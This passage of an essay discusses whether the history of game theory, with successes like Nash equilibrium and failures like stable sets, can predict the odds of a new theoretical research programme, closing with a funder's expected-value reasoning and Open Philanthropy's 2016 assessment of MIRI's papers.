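The anonymous critic told Altair that people forget the mathematics that never proved useful, and the same objection could apply to all of these lessons. One theory's success is very little evidence of another's odds. To estimate those odds, one would have to list the theories that excited patrons in 1950, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and count the successes. Nobody who appeals to game theory in these arguments seems to have done that.

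The history can still be useful because it includes failures as well as a success, and many of the same people and patrons were involved in both. Nash equilibrium spread while stable sets faded, and linear programming found users while the theory of duels did not. Economists hardly used Nash equilibrium in 1955, but it was common in their work in 1990. We can ask what differed between these cases, such as whether anyone could specify the payoffs or had a problem the theory could express. There are few such comparisons, and people chose them knowing the outcomes, so they can suggest questions to ask about a new theory but can't predict whether it will succeed.

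A funder still needs an estimate of the odds. A programme that costs $5 million and would be worth $1 billion if it worked is worth funding at a 1 per cent chance of success but not at 0.1 per cent. The funder cannot tell from the history of game theory which figure is closer to the truth, so they have to judge the theory's own results, as Open Philanthropy tried to do with MIRI's papers in 2016.
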